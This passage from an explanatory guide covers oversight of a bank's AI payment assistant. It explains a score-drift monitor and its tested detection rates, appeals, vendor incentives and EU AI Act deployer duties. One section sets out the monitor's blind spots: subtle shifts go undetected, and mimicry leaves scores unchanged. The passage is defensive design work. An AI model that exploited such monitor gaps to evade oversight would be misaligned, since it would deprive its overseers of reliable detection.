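where the maximum is over every possible score x. It raises an alarm if D is unusually large.

Leong tested the monitor 800 times, using four classifiers and five kinds of change, such as paraphrased requests and text designed to fool a classifier. In 86.8% of the tests, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on matching traffic that had not changed. When it compared 100 scores at a time, it took about 40 items on average to raise the alarm. Between 2% and 10% of unchanged streams set off a false alarm, depending on the classifier. On more varied traffic, the false-alarm rate was 5.4 times higher unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

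These changes were abrupt, mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones, and the bank's would probably be subtler. If fraud tripled from 1% to 3% of payments, D could rise by at most 0.02. Two sets of 100 scores typically differ by about 0.12 by chance, so the monitor would not detect the increase. If each set held a week's scores, about 47,000 payments, chance differences would shrink to about 0.006 and the bank could detect the increase, but a week late.

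The monitor also detects only changes in scores. If fraudsters learn to imitate honest customers perfectly, the scores may hardly change even as the system misses more fraud. An alarm is a reason to repeat the tests in step 3, but they are still needed when there is no alarm.

### Step 6: Make blocks visible and pay for real outcomes

The bank tells customers when it has delayed or stopped a payment and lets them appeal to a second reviewer. Suppose 300 of the 1,200 customers with stopped payments appeal, and the second reviewer releases 60 of those payments. The bank had counted those 60 harmless payments as caught fraud. Appeals therefore reveal false positives with little extra work, but they rarely reveal misses, because a fraudster whose payment went through has no reason to appeal.

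Attackers can use block notices to learn what triggers a block, so a notice should explain how to appeal without naming the signal that raised the score. A company can also keep appeals low by hiding the appeal button. If appeals fall while complaints to staff or regulators rise, customers have probably stopped trying to appeal.

Payment terms can also discourage escalation. Suppose the bank pays its vendor 50p for each payment that the assistant completes without staff, so the vendor loses 50p with every escalation. Under a better contract, the vendor would earn 50p for a completed payment only if nobody reported fraud within 60 days. It would earn the same for each escalation that met the bank's written criteria, even if the payment proved harmless. If the bank paid for an escalation only when it uncovered fraud, the vendor would still lose 50p each time the assistant escalated a harmless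 payment.

Under these terms the vendor might send staff too many easy cases, though the false-positive limit would restrain it. The bank would also have to check a sample of escalations and wait two months to settle each bill. Disputes over what counts as a correct hand-off, or a rise in escalations that barely meet the criteria, would suggest that the terms are failing. Fin already charges for hand-offs that a client builds into a procedure, but paying for all correct hand-offs is a proposal that no published trial has tested.

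### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The Act's main oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, and whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on its purpose. The privacy association IAPP contrasts an assistant that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants, route insurance claims or assess creditworthiness. The bank's payment assistant might not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the bank used it to decide who gets a loan. IAPP advises companies to write down the reasons for their classification.

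Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's page on the article, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers.

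Article 26 sets out deployers' own duties. According to the European Commission's page on the article, deployers must assign competent and supported overseers, follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately and, for the uses listed in Annex III, tell people that an AI system is making or assisting decisions about them.

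Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. A deployer that kept them for only six months could not do a review like U.S. Bank's, which went back more than three years. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, and they keep the logs as part of the records they must already keep under that law.

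Naming overseers is not enough. IAPP warns that teams often treat an organisation chart as proof of oversight. The tests in steps 3 and 5 would be better evidence, because they show whether reviewers have the time and skill to catch problems.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

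The amended Article 4 already requires deployers, including those of lower-risk systems, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Enforcement began in August 2026. The bank's measures could include teaching reviewers why they tend to miss rare frauds.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act set no limit on false positives or misses. A deployer of a high-risk system will still have to choose both limits and be ready to explain how its overseers can do their job within them.
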